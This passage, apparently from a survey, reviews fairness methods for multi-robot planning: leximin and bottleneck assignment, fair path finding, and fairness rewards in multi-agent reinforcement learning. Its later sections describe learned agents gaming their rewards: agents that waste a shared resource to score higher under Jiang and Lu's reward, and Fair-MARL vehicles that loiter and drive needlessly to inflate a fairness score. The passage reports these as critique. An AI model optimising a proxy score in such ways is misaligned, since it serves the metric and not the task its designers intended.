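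Instead of using a fixed period, a planner can keep a running account, as the proportional-fair scheduler does with each phone's average throughput. The robots of Asano and colleagues each carry a number called patience, which grows whenever a robot takes an action less useful for its own trip than the one it would have taken alone. When robots meet, they compare these numbers, and the system learns to let the one with the higher number go first. Patience serves as an estimate of delay, which is not known exactly until the trip ends. According to Briscoe, such an account can drop a cost once the user has settled it, for example out of a quota.

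### Taking turns at a crossroads

In *Fair and Safe* (Shi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a central program decides at each time step which self-driving car at a crossroads may follow its planned path while the others give way. The choice depends on how long each car has been waiting, how long ago it last had a turn, and its share of the turns in the last 50 steps (2.5 seconds). A car that has had at least half of those turns is ineligible as long as another car is available. The program also adjusts each car's score according to how far it is above or below the other cars' scores.

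Both waiting terms stop growing after ten steps, which is half a second, so a car that has waited five seconds scores no higher on them than one that has waited half a second. In heavy traffic the average delay was 2 to 4 seconds. The rule therefore spreads out turns over short periods but does little for the car that has waited longest.

In simulations, Shi and colleagues compared their controller with an all-way stop and with timed traffic signals, and calculated Jain's index from the number of turns each car had received. When traffic was heavy and balanced across the four roads, the index was about 0.95 for their controller and 0.84 for the all-way stop. When traffic was heavy and very uneven, the index was 0.95 for their controller and 0.80 for timed signals, and the average delay was 4.1 seconds with their controller and 7.1 seconds with the signals. No cars collided, although in several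 runs two cars passed within 14 centimetres of each other.

The ranking for evenness changes if delay is the quantity compared. In the balanced heavy traffic, the cars' delays had a mean of 2.18 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.26 under the new controller, against 5.28 and 2.66 under the all-way stop. Jain's index for the delays is then 0.75 for the new controller and 0.80 for the all-way stop. Few drivers would call the all-way stop fairer, since their average wait was more than twice as long and the longest wait was 9.3 seconds instead of 3.6. An index of turns ranks the two controllers more sensibly here, because an index of delays can be high when the delays are long but similar.

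Counting turns works only because Shi and colleagues gave every car's planned path the same travel time in their simulation. They note that Jain's index and the Gini coefficient would not be valid measures of fairness otherwise. At a real crossroads, a car going left across traffic takes longer than one going right, so it needs more time steps to get through. Its count of turns would have to be divided by the number it would need on an empty road.

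## How is a fair plan found when tasks cannot be split?

A controller can easily even out cars' turns at a crossroads when each turn lasts a twentieth of a second, and link capacity can be divided even more finely. But a delivery can't be split, so a team of robots has to choose from a list of separate plans. The theorem that guarantees a max-min fair allocation doesn't cover such a list.

### When no plan is fair

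Suppose two robots at one depot have two errands, one of 1 km and one of 3 km, and each robot takes one. The two possible plans give the robots distances of (1, 3) and (3, 1), and neither plan is min-max fair. Switching from (1, 3) to (3, 1) would cut robot 2's distance from 3 km to 1 km and raise only robot 1's, which was the lower of the two. The same argument rules out (3, 1). Radunović and Le Boudec used the same two points in an artificial example and knew of no real networking problem that produced such a set, but assigning two errands to two robots produces one.

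Proportional fairness can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, two plans give a pair of robots utilities of (9, 2) and (5, 4). The percentage changes in utility sum to +56% for a switch from the first plan to the second and +30% for a switch back, so neither plan satisfies Kelly's inequality, although (5, 4) has the larger product, 20 against 18.

Alternating between the plans fixes this. If the team uses the second plan for a fraction p of the time, the average utilities are 9 − 4p and 2 + 2p. Their product is 18 + 10p − 8p², which is largest at p = 10/16, or 62.5%. The averages are then (6.5, 3.25), with a product of 21.1. Switching from this mix to either plan alone raises one utility and lowers the other by the same percentage, 38% for the first plan and 23% for the second, so Kelly's inequality holds. The team would use the first plan on three days out of eight and the second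 on the other five. The two robots with the 1 km and 3 km errands would swap every day and average 2 km each, which is min-max fair.

Alternation works only if the same choice keeps coming up and a good day can make up for a bad one. For a one-off mission, the planner needs a rule that always selects at least one plan from a finite list. Leximin and the largest Nash product both do this, though several plans may tie. Both rules select (5, 4) here, but they can disagree. If the first plan gave (9, 3) instead, it would have the larger Nash product, 27 to 20, but leximin would still select (5, 4).

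According to *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022), if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each participant and budgets are equal, the leximin allocation also maximises the Nash product, whether or not the items can be split. A team of robots meets these conditions if the aim is to share out equally valuable jobs and each robot either can or can't do a given job.

Some researchers use the term "max-min fairness" for leximin. Ye and colleagues call their division of port jobs among trucking companies max-min fair, but they define this by comparing sorted lists of job counts, which is leximin. If two companies share three jobs, job counts of (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both leximin optimal, though neither is max-min fair in the strict sense. Ye and colleagues break such ties by cost, so their method always returns an answer.

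### One task per robot

The simplest planning problem has as many robots as goals, and each robot goes to one goal. Three robots can do this in 6 ways, and ten robots in 3.6 million. Suppose the distances in kilometres are:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Robot B | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Robot C | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The Hungarian algorithm, the standard method for minimising total cost, sends A to goal 1, B to goal 2 and C to goal 3. The total is 12 km, but C drives 9 km of it. Bottleneck assignment minimises the longest trip instead. MacAlpine, Price and Stone (2015) use it in *SCRAM* to position simulated soccer robots. Their algorithm allows robot-goal pairs one at a time, from shortest to longest, and checks after each whether it can match one more robot to a goal of its own.

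1. The 1 km pair matches A to goal 1.
2. The 2 km pair matches B to goal 2.
3. The 3, 5 and 6 km pairs don't help, because C still has no goal that it may go to.
4. The 7 km pair lets C go to goal 2. B holds that goal but can move to goal 3, which is free.

Every robot now has a goal, so no plan can have a longest trip shorter than 7 km. The method stops at this first complete matching, which may not be the best one for the other robots. Sending A to goal 3 and B to goal 1 keeps the longest trip at 7 km and shortens the second-longest.

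| Plan | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| First plan with the shortest longest trip | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Leximin | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Repeating the method finds the leximin plan. The planner fixes C's trip to goal 2, removes C and goal 2 from the table, and solves the bottleneck problem again for A and B. Either A drives 1 km and B drives 6, or A drives 5 km and B drives 3. The planner picks the second option because its longest trip is shorter. This plan still isn't min-max fair, because lengthening only B's shorter trip would cut A's from 5 km to 1 km. Any min-max fair plan is also the leximin plan, so no plan in this table is min-max fair.

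Repetition can miss the leximin plan when distances tie. In an example equivalent to one in *A Greedy and Distributable Approach to the Lexicographic Bottleneck Assignment Problem* (Khoo, Wood and colleagues, 2020), robot 1 is 2 km from both goals, while robot 2 is 1 km from goal 1 and 2 km from goal 2. The best plan sends robot 1 to goal 2 and robot 2 to goal 1, with trips of 2 and 1 km. But the longest trip is 2 km under either plan, so the method may first fix robot 1's trip to goal 1, which leaves robot 2 with a 2 km trip too. Khoo and colleagues prove that repetition always finds the leximin plan when all distances differ. Precisely measured distances almost never tie, but path lengths counted in grid steps often do.

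The algorithm also detects when its answer is guaranteed to be the leximin optimum. For each pair in the plan, it checks whether forbidding that pair would make the longest trip longer. If so, every optimal plan contains the pair, and the algorithm can fix all such pairs at once. With n robots, it takes on the order of n³ operations, compared with n⁴ for the standard exact method. *Collision Avoidance Based on Robust Lexicographic Task Assignment* (2020) keeps robots from colliding by using a safety margin equal to the amount the longest trip would grow if a pair were forbidden.

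The robots can also run the algorithm of Khoo and colleagues without a central computer, by exchanging messages. In a test with ten robots, this took 111 rounds of messages when every robot could reach every other directly, and 555 when each could reach only its neighbours and some messages needed five hops.

MacAlpine and colleagues describe another way to find the leximin plan, by minimizing a total. The planner ranks all the distances from shortest to longest and replaces them with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each number exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, so the plan with the smallest total is the leximin plan. In the table above, the leximin plan totals 8 + 4 + 32 = 44, and the other two plans total 49 and 131.

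The numbers become enormous, however. With 300 robots there are 90,000 pairs, and the largest number has 90,000 binary digits. That calculation took 40 seconds. A version of the repeated method that handles ties correctly took 0.4 seconds for 300 robots and 14 seconds for 1,000. A faster rule minimises the longest trip and then, among the plans that tie, the sum of squared distances. It took 0.35 seconds for 1,000 robots and about two minutes for 10,000. It also selects the leximin plan in the table above, whose sum of squares is 83, compared with 86 for the other plan.

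Leximin assignment also prevents collisions in open space if the robots are points that drive in straight lines at the same speed. Suppose two of them met. Both would have driven the same distance by then, so swapping their goals at the meeting point would leave the same two trip lengths. Each new route would bend at that point, so driving straight to the new goal would be shorter, and the original plan could not have been leximin optimal. Real robots have width and must avoid obstacles, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

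Obstacles also make the distance table slow to fill in, because every entry requires a path search. Aakash and Saha (2024), in *Optimal Makespan in a Minute Timespan!*, start from straight-line distances, which can't exceed the real ones, and search for a path only when the answer might depend on it. In their example with four robots and four goals, an initial limit of 4 on trip length leaves one robot without a goal. The two shortest straight-line distances that might help are 4.12 and 4.24, and a search shows that the real paths are 4.5 and 5.5 long. Raising the limit to 4.5 gives every robot a goal, so the method never searches for paths whose straight-line distance is more than 4.5. Their algorithm handles hundreds of robots but ignores collisions between them. Waiting to avoid collisions can only lengthen the trips, so the makespan it finds is the best case.

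### Many tasks per robot

When each robot takes several parcels, no such table exists, because how much a parcel adds to a robot's route depends on what else the robot carries and the order of its stops. Four robots can divide 20 parcels in about 1.1 trillion ways, even ignoring the order of stops. Finding the plan whose longest route is as short as possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even without driving, deciding whether two robots can divide a list of jobs into equal amounts of working time is NP-hard.

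Ye and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting jobs. Each job takes one unit of capacity, whichever company does it, so they can treat jobs as units flowing through a network and find the fairest and cheapest division in polynomial time.

Planners that compare distances usually find a good plan without proving that it is the best. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) plan drone routes over hilly terrain with obstacles by minimising half the total distance plus half the longest route. Both parts are monotonic, so a pointless detour never improves the score. Because the weights are equal, the planner accepts a change that shortens the longest route by 1 km if it adds less than 1 km to the total.

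The planner first assigns tasks one by one, starting with the most expensive, and gives each to the drone for which the score rises least. It then puts each drone's stops in a sensible order and tries five kinds of change:

- moving a task to another drone
- swapping two tasks between drones
- reversing part of one drone's route
- exchanging whole stretches of route between two drones
- shifting tasks at the boundary between two drones' areas to shorten the longer route

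The search keeps a change only if the score falls, concentrates on the drones with the longest routes, and stops when a full round brings no improvement. None of these changes can improve the final plan, but a larger rearrangement might.

The planner had the best average score of the ten methods that Li and colleagues compared on ten test sets. Three of those methods show the trade-off.

| Method | Score | Total distance | Longest route |
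|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative exchange (the new planner) | 1,263 | 1,773 | 752 |
| Load-balanced assignment | 1,367 | 2,004 | 730 |
| Nearest insertion | 1,528 | 1,741 | 1,315 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their planner did best on the score, total distance and makespan (the longest route), but in their results it came second on total distance and makespan. It was within 2% of the best total distance and 3% of the best makespan, and no other method did well on both. This result is more useful than the planner's best score, since the new planner was the one built to minimise that score.

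Coverage planning, in which a team must sweep a whole area, is closer to dividing link capacity smoothly, because the planner can cut the area into small cells. *Priority-Aware Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning* first sends robots to urgent zones, then draws one long path through the remaining area and cuts it into pieces. It chooses the cuts so that the robot with the most total work, urgent and remaining, has as little as possible. A robot that has already done a lot of urgent work therefore gets a shorter piece. On nine maps, this reduced the priority-weighted time to finish the urgent zones by 62.5% on average, compared with an older planner that ignored priorities, but made the whole job about 10% longer.

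Balance, measured by the ratio of the longest path to the average path, worsens as the team grows. Most of the change comes between 10 and 15 robots.

| Robots | Priority-aware planner | Older planner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 15 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 1.21 |

At 1.27, a perfectly even division of the same work would finish about a fifth sooner. The two planners differ by no more than the variation between trials, so the urgent zones probably aren't the main cause of the imbalance. The paper attributes it to how the older planner cuts up the path, a method the new planner also uses. A likely reason is that each robot's share shrinks as the team grows but the drive to reach it does not, so that drive becomes a larger part of the robot's work.

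### Tasks that depend on one another

Tasks can also require the same limited tools. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Planning* (Pozanco and Borrajo, 2022) describes three warehouse robots with eight jobs at different places. Three of the jobs need a hammer, and there are only two hammers. The plan with the least driving gives all eight jobs to one robot and uses 9 units of energy. The fastest plan uses two robots and takes 6 time steps. The third robot is idle in both plans.

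Pozanco and Borrajo define four fairness objectives. Two use the number of jobs per robot: one maximises the smallest number, and the other minimises the gap between the largest and smallest. Dividing eight jobs among three robots as 4, 2 and 2 satisfies the first as well as 3, 3 and 2 does, but only 3, 3 and 2 minimises the gap. The other two objectives do the same with each robot's workload, measured by the cost of its actions. Robots could improve either workload score by driving in circles, so Pozanco and Borrajo add minimising total cost as a second objective.

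The simpler way to find such plans is to assign jobs to robots first, using estimated costs, and then plan the actions. This can give each of the three robots a hammer job, which makes planning impossible because there are only two hammers. The other method assigns jobs and plans actions together. It adds a counter for each robot's jobs and a final step whose cost depends on how the jobs were divided. It avoids impossible assignments, but it is slower and handles only objectives based on the number of jobs each robot gets.

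Pozanco and Borrajo tested two methods, assigning jobs first and planning everything together, on 180 standard planning problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. A planner that ignored fairness solved 175. Assigning jobs first solved 170 to 174, with plan-cost scores about 1.2 times worse and fairness scores about 2.2 times better. Planning everything together solved only 141 or 142.

Madagascar, a planner with no fairness objective, had the best score for the smallest workload. It looks for plans with few parallel steps but doesn't minimize the number of actions, so it kept more robots busy with unnecessary work. Its plans also had the worst scores for cost, so ranking the planners by smallest workload alone would have put the most wasteful one first.

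### Paths that must not collide

Robots that already have destinations can still delay one another on the way. In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, Anand, Ali and Banerjee study agents on a grid, where two agents may not occupy the same cell or swap cells. An agent's welfare is the value it gets for arriving minus a cost for every step, including waits. This is the conversion from cost to utility discussed earlier, with a separate fixed value for each agent.

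The paper sets three conditions:

- **ε-envy-freeness:** no two agents' welfares differ by more than a tolerance ε.
- **Max-min fairness:** the smallest welfare is as large as possible.
- **Proportional fairness:** the plan satisfies Kelly's inequality.

Economists say that people envy one another when they prefer each other's shares. The condition here is simpler and only limits inequality.

Two search algorithms look for plans that meet all three conditions. Fair-ICTS starts from the length of each agent's shortest path and lists every combination of paths with those lengths that avoids collisions. If none of them is envy-free, it allows one agent an extra step and tries again. Fair-CBS starts from the shortest paths. When two agents would collide, it considers two cases, one in which the first agent must avoid that cell at that time and one in which the second must. Both algorithms store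 the envy-free plans they find, discard every plan that fails the max-min or proportional test against the other stored plans, and return the remaining one with the highest total welfare.

This final filter can reject every plan. Suppose two corridors cross, and two agents would reach the crossing at the same moment. Each has a welfare of 0.6 if it doesn't wait and 0.5 if it does. The sensible plans make one agent wait, giving welfares of (0.5, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.5). Switching from either plan to the other raises one agent's welfare by 20% and lowers the other's by 17%, so both plans fail Kelly's inequality. The algorithm's max-min test also rejects both, since the agent that waits could gain if the better-off agent waited instead.

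There may be no proportionally fair plan even when the agents are not identical. The number of steps an agent could wait before its welfare reached zero is its welfare without waiting, divided by the welfare it loses per step of waiting. When a single wait by either agent would resolve the conflict, neither plan is proportionally fair if the two agents' numbers differ by less than 1. Otherwise, the fair plan makes the agent with the larger number wait.

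The paper proves that Fair-CBS returns a fair plan if one exists, so its guarantee allows for cases where none does. Its theorem for Fair-ICTS states that the algorithm finds a fair plan whenever a collision-free solution exists, but the two corridors are a counterexample. Neither algorithm has a fallback for when there is no fair plan, though choosing the stored plan with the largest Nash product would provide one.

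If the tolerance ε is below 0.1, neither of the two plans passes the envy test. Fair-ICTS then keeps lengthening the paths until both agents lose a step, and returns (0.5, 0.5). One agent's wait helps neither of them, but the later tests can't detect this because the algorithm never stored the better plans. Fair-CBS lengthens a path only to avoid a collision, so it would return no plan.

Anand and colleagues ran both algorithms on four maps, from an empty 16 × 16 grid to one of 81 × 65 cells with obstacles. They used 100 random sets of starts and destinations per setting and a 60-second limit. Fair-ICTS was much faster.

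| Map | Fair-ICTS | Fair-CBS |
|---|---|---|
| Small (16 × 16) | under 0.04 s | 0.6–34.6 s |
| Medium (32 × 32 and 48 × 48) | under 1.2 s | up to 32 s and 12 s |
| Largest (81 × 65) | 0.04–3 s | 7–92 s |

The longest time, 92 seconds, is above the stated limit. Success rates fell with more agents and were generally higher on larger maps, where agents have more room to avoid one another. A run counted as a success if the algorithm found a solution in time, so the failures may include empty filters as well as timeouts. The experiments also didn't measure how much welfare was lost by choosing fair plans.

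The tests use random values, so an agent's cost per step could be almost high enough to make even its shortest trip worthless. One wait could then push its welfare below zero. Kelly's inequality divides by welfare, so an improvement for that agent would then count as a loss.

The paper also considers agents that might misreport their costs to get a better path, and designs payments meant to make reporting true costs each agent's best choice. It states that no agent loses by taking part, but this follows directly from its definition of an agent's utility, which replaces any negative result with zero. A real operator whose payment exceeded its gain would still lose money.

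*Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had considered fairness in path finding before. Pozanco and Borrajo's work doesn't disprove this, because their planners divide goals among agents, a problem they distinguish from path finding. Asano and colleagues' 2023 work is a clearer precedent. Their robots also travel from given starts to given goals, a run fails if any two collide, and fairness is measured by how evenly the robots share the delays. FairFly had applied a fairness objective to drone flights in 2020. It may still be true that nobody had combined given starts and goals, collision avoidance and a fairness measure with a systematic search for paths on a grid.

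## Can robots learn to share the work fairly?

Most of the planners described so far need to know where every robot and every goal is, but a robot in a large warehouse or a disaster zone often knows only what its own sensors and its neighbours report. Researchers have therefore tried to train robots to divide work fairly using only this information.

Robots can learn to share work through multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each robot, or agent, runs a policy, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into its next action. A training program runs the team through many simulated missions, called episodes, and adjusts the policies towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. In the most common arrangement, the training program has information about the whole team, but afterwards each robot acts only on its own observations and on messages from nearby robots. The robots usually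 share one reward, the team's total, which is the same whether they split the work or one robot does nearly all of it. Designers therefore have to change the reward to get a fair division.

### Rewarding agents for staying near the average

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a reward of its own:

reward = (ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

uᵢ is agent i's average income per time step so far, ū is the average of uᵢ over the team, c is the most an agent can earn in one step, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.1. The numerator rises as the team uses more of the resource, and the denominator grows as the agent's income moves away from the team average in either direction.

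Suppose four agents share a machine that gives its current user an income of 1 per step. If they take equal turns, each has an average income of 0.25 and a reward of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. If one agent never leaves the machine, its reward falls to 0.25/3.1 ≈ 0.08.

Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies under this reward use the whole resource and divide it equally. The proof assumes that the agents can divide the resource in any proportion over time. When they cannot divide all of it equally, they can get a higher reward by wasting some. Two agents with incomes of 0.55 and 0.45 each get a reward of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If both cut their income to 0.3, each gets 0.3/0.1 = 3, although both are worse off. This happens because an income only 10% away from the average halves the reward.

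A single policy had trouble pursuing efficiency and fairness at once, so Jiang and Lu's system, FEN (Fair-Efficient Network), gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. One sub-policy pursues ordinary income, and training pushes the other three to behave differently from one another. Every 25 or 50 steps, the controller picks a sub-policy, usually the income-seeking one when the agent's income is below average and one of the others when it is above.

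The table gives results for four agents and one machine on a small grid. A share is the fraction of time that an agent uses the machine.

| Training | Machine in use | CV of shares | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent maximises its own income | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| All maximise the smallest income | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FEN's reward without the controller | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
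| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Maximising the smallest income, the obvious way to apply max-min fairness, left the machine idle more than half the time. Jiang and Lu attribute this to how hard it is for one agent to influence a number that depends on the whole team.

In another test, ten characters ate ghosts and grew larger and faster with each one, so a small early lead tended to grow. With FEN the team ate 830 ghosts, compared with 791 when each character pursued its own income, and the CV fell from 0.86 to 0.06. The sub-policies for stepping aside had learned to avoid the ghosts. Replacing them with random movement gave a total of 834 and a CV of 0.08, though the lowest individual count fell from 79 ghosts to 66. Most of the gain therefore came from the controller's choice of when a character should step aside.

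### Learning under a welfare function

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise FEN for measuring fairness by the coefficient of variation, which doesn't guarantee efficiency, and for assuming that all agents have equal access to resources. They train agents to maximise a welfare function, which combines each agent's total reward into a single number. The function must treat all agents alike, rise when one agent gains and none loses, and rise when reward moves from a better-off agent to a worse-off one.

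Alpha-fairness meets these conditions for any α above 0. So does the generalised Gini function, which sorts the totals from smallest to largest, multiplies them by decreasing weights and adds the results. In the earlier example, four robots share a charging dock for 1, 2, 4 and 5 hours on Monday and 2, 2, 2 and 6 hours on Tuesday. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, Monday scores 3.6 and Tuesday 4.25. Giving any robot more charging time raises this score but can lower Jain's index.

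In training, the welfare function gives more weight to improvements for agents with less reward. Zimmer and colleagues give each agent two networks, one for its own reward and one for the team's welfare. Training starts with the selfish network and shifts gradually to the welfare network over the first half of the run, because an agent has to be able to collect reward before it can usefully share any.

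They tested this on nine simulated traffic lights in a 3 × 3 grid, where each light's reward is minus the waiting time at its crossing. Their method with the Gini function gave the lowest waiting times. FEN had a lower CV than randomly chosen signals but the longest total waiting time of all the methods. Its training also did not converge, so its poor result can't be attributed to its measure of fairness alone.

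Zimmer and colleagues couldn't apply alpha-fairness to the traffic lights because the rewards were negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. As with costs, a designer could solve this only by adding a constant whose size affects the result.

Ju and colleagues give the same idea a firmer mathematical basis for a central controller that chooses actions for all agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning values a situation as the reward now plus the value of the situation that follows. This works when the objective is a sum of rewards, but under proportional fairness the value of one more unit depends on how much the agent will have collected by the end. Ju and colleagues therefore optimise how often the system visits each situation and takes each action there. Each agent's expected total is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so the optimisation is convex and a computer can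 solve it efficiently.

Because the controller may choose actions at random, a max-min fair allocation of these expected totals exists even when tasks can't be divided. The work may still be split very unevenly on any single day.

A controller that doesn't know the environment in advance has to learn from experience. Ju and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far such a controller falls short of the best fair policy, on average per episode. The limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. It also grows with the square of the number of agents. As before, every reward must be positive.

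*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, extends guarantees beyond the central controller to which they were previously limited. Its method updates one agent's policy at a time in random order, and each update takes account of the ones before it. The paper proves that the team's alpha-fair score never falls from one round to the next, and that the policies approach a state where no agent could raise the score by changing its own policy alone. The proof requires positive rewards and agents that observe everything, and the practical algorithms only approximate the procedure it covers.

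Xu and colleagues tested two such algorithms on simulated groups that harvest apples. In one game, apples grow back only if the group leaves enough of them. The fair algorithms collected slightly more apples in total than algorithms designed to maximise the total directly, and divided them more evenly. In a second game, someone has to clean a river before apples will grow. The fair algorithms increased the total harvest only minimally in this game, and an older method without guarantees seemed to do better.

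Training became unstable when α was above 1, because the agent with the lowest reward then dominates the objective. If that agent stops improving, the whole team's training suffers. In networks with random traffic, there was some reason to set α to 2 or more, but that may not be possible with learned policies.

### Fair-MARL's reward and its four variants

Driving is a burden, so Aloor and colleagues measure fairness by the spread of the distances vehicles travel instead of a welfare function. In their system, called Fair-MARL after its code, simulated vehicles must each reach a different goal on a flat map with obstacles. Each vehicle controls its own acceleration, senses only what lies within a fixed radius, and exchanges messages with other vehicles in range.

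Each vehicle receives the positions of the two nearest goals and, for each goal, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as a vehicle approaches that goal. Aloor and colleagues chose two goals by trial, after finding that vehicles with no information about goals wandered and that vehicles told only the nearest goal tended to linger around it even when another vehicle had already taken it. If all the nearby goals are occupied, a vehicle can ask for the position of the nearest free one.

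During training, the program assigns each vehicle a goal and rewards it at every step with minus its distance to that goal. A vehicle also earns a single bonus on arrival, after which it stays put, and pays a penalty for each collision. The fairness reward is an optional extra. It starts from the score

F = μ/(σ + ε),

where μ is the average distance that the vehicles have driven since the start of the episode, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and ε prevents division by zero. F is 1/CV apart from that small constant. The reward is

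R = λ tanh(F − τ₀),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, λ sets the size of the reward and τ₀ sets the score at which it changes from a penalty to a bonus. A score 1 above τ₀ earns 0.76λ and a score 2 above it earns 0.96λ. The function suits 1/CV, which has no upper limit, because it stops a few nearly equal episodes from dominating the training.

Aloor and colleagues name both distance and time as things to share fairly, but the score F uses only distance. If a vehicle stands still for most of the episode, only the distance it drove affects the score.

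Xu and colleagues criticise rewards such as FEN's for depending on history, because the same action in the same situation can then earn different amounts. Fair-MARL's reward also depends on history, but the inputs listed for a vehicle are positions, velocities and the state of nearby goals, none of which records how far any vehicle has driven. A vehicle can learn habits that usually lead to even distances, but it has no direct way to tell that it has driven more than the others today.

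The experiment compared four ways of training:

- **Random:** each vehicle gets a random goal at the start of the episode.
- **Total distance:** at every step, the program assigns goals so that the total distance is as small as possible.
- **Min-max:** at every step, it assigns goals so that the longest distance is as small as possible.
- **Min-max with fairness reward:** the same assignment, plus R.

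All four trained with three vehicles, three goals and three obstacles. Aloor and colleagues then tested each over 100 episodes with 3, 5, 7 and 10 vehicles on a map of the same size. Nobody assigned goals during the tests, so the vehicles had to divide the goals among themselves using what they had learned.

### What the fairness cost in distance

The first table gives the median F, with the equivalent Jain's index in brackets. The index here is F²/(1 + F²).

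| Training | 3 vehicles | 5 vehicles | 7 vehicles | 10 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.84 (0.77) | 1.50 (0.69) | 1.38 (0.66) | 1.32 (0.64) |
| Total distance | 1.86 (0.78) | 1.36 (0.65) | 1.16 (0.57) | 1.05 (0.52) |
| Min-max | 2.11 (0.82) | 1.58 (0.71) | 1.35 (0.65) | 1.30 (0.63) |
| Min-max with fairness reward | 2.09 (0.81) | 1.71 (0.75) | 1.40 (0.66) | 1.30 (0.63) |

The second gives the median total distance, in the simulator's units.

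| Training | 3 vehicles | 5 vehicles | 7 vehicles | 10 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.42 | 6.67 | 9.42 | 13.79 |
| Total distance | 4.08 | 5.47 | 7.40 | 10.04 |
| Min-max | 4.06 | 5.81 | 7.64 | 10.58 |
| Min-max with fairness reward | 4.04 | 5.60 | 8.12 | 11.68 |

Aloor and colleagues summarise the result as 21% more fairness for 7% more distance, comparing the last row of each table with total-distance training. Both figures are averages over the four team sizes. The extra distance grew with team size: teams of three travelled 1% less, while teams of five, seven and ten travelled 2%, 10% and 16% more. The gain in F was 12% with three vehicles and between 21% and 26% with the larger teams, so it didn't keep growing as the extra distance did.

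The size of the gain also depends on how fairness is measured. By Jain's index, the same results are about 14% fairer instead of 21%. For ten vehicles, the index rises from 0.52 to 0.63, which means the team shared the driving about as evenly as if 6.3 vehicles had split it equally, up from 5.2. Even after this improvement, the distances were far from equal.

Most of the gain in fairness came from the min-max assignment. On its own, min-max training raised F by 17% on average and added less than 4% to the distance. The fairness reward clearly helped only with five vehicles, where F rose from 1.58 to 1.71 and the total distance fell. With three vehicles, it made almost no difference. With ten, F was 1.30 with or without the reward, but the reward increased the distance by 10%, from 10.58 to 11.68 units.

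A second experiment weakens the case for dropping the fairness reward. Aloor and colleagues trained three vehicles to spread out around a circle and again tested up to ten. With ten vehicles, min-max training alone had an F of 1.03, and only 83% of the vehicles reached a place. They also drove twice as far as those trained on total distance (10.64 against 5.32). Adding the fairness reward raised F to 1.16 and the success rate to 99%, and cut the distance to 6.37. But in this task, with a team much larger than the one in training, the simplest objective, total distance, was slightly fairer still. Its F was 1.18 and its vehicles drove 16% less than with the reward, although its success rate was a little lower, at 97%.

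The policies trained to form a circle also worked for other shapes without retraining. When teams of five had to form a line, an arrow or a figure of eight, at least 96% of the vehicles trained with the fairness reward found a place. In all three shapes they scored higher on F than vehicles trained on total distance, though they drove 32% farther to form the line and 23% farther to form the arrow.

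The comparisons seem to rest on one trained model per variant. Two training runs of the same method can differ noticeably, so gaps of a few percent, such as 1.35 versus 1.40, may be due to chance. The gap in distance at ten vehicles is larger, and it grows steadily with team size.

The tables also leave out an obvious benchmark. A central computer that knew all the positions could work out a min-max assignment for ten vehicles almost instantly. Comparing the vehicles' results with that assignment would show how much fairness they lose by following a learned policy based only on what each vehicle can observe nearby.

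### Loitering and missed goals

Aloor and colleagues explain where the extra distance came from. On crowded maps, the vehicles near a goal were often not the ones that the fair assignment had matched to it. A vehicle far from its own fair goal then moved around without approaching it, because a vehicle that has driven less than the others can raise F by driving more. The reward encourages this because the fairness reward comes at every step, while the bonus for arriving comes only once, and a vehicle that has arrived can no longer add to its distance.

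Aloor and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance between the two rewards, but they trained only teams of three, and the right balance may differ for a team of ten. A reward based on the longest distance wouldn't encourage extra driving, because extra driving could never improve it.

F counts only how far the vehicles drove, so a vehicle that wanders until time runs out can make the distances look more even. With ten vehicles, the random variant had the highest F of all, 1.32, although its vehicles drove the farthest and about one in five never reached a goal. In an example with three vehicles, random training scored 6.50 even though one vehicle failed to arrive, while min-max training with the fairness reward scored 6.14 and all three arrived.

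A fairness score for a team therefore means little without the success rate beside it. Aloor and colleagues report both, and they reject the random variant for this reason. The success rate also matters in their comparison with FEN. FEN's F was between 1.01 and 1.08, below the 1.30 to 2.09 of their own method, but only 10% of FEN's vehicles reached a goal. FEN evidently never learned to navigate in this setting, so the test can't show whether its reward would make competent vehicles fair.

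DISPATCH, by Liu and colleagues, builds on Fair-MARL and keeps its distance-based reward. *Spatiotemporal Continual Federated Learning for Agentic Multi-UAV Edge Networks* (2026) also rewards drones directly for a variance-based score, with Jain's index of the fleet's load as one of the five terms in the reward.

### Setting a minimum instead of a bonus

With a fairness bonus, the designer sets the bonus's weight and then sees how fair the team becomes. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer set the level of fairness instead. Training maximises the task reward while requiring Jain's index of the workloads to stay at or above a threshold τ. The program subtracts λ(τ − J) from the reward, where J is the current index. It raises λ while the team is below the threshold and lowers λ when the team is above it.

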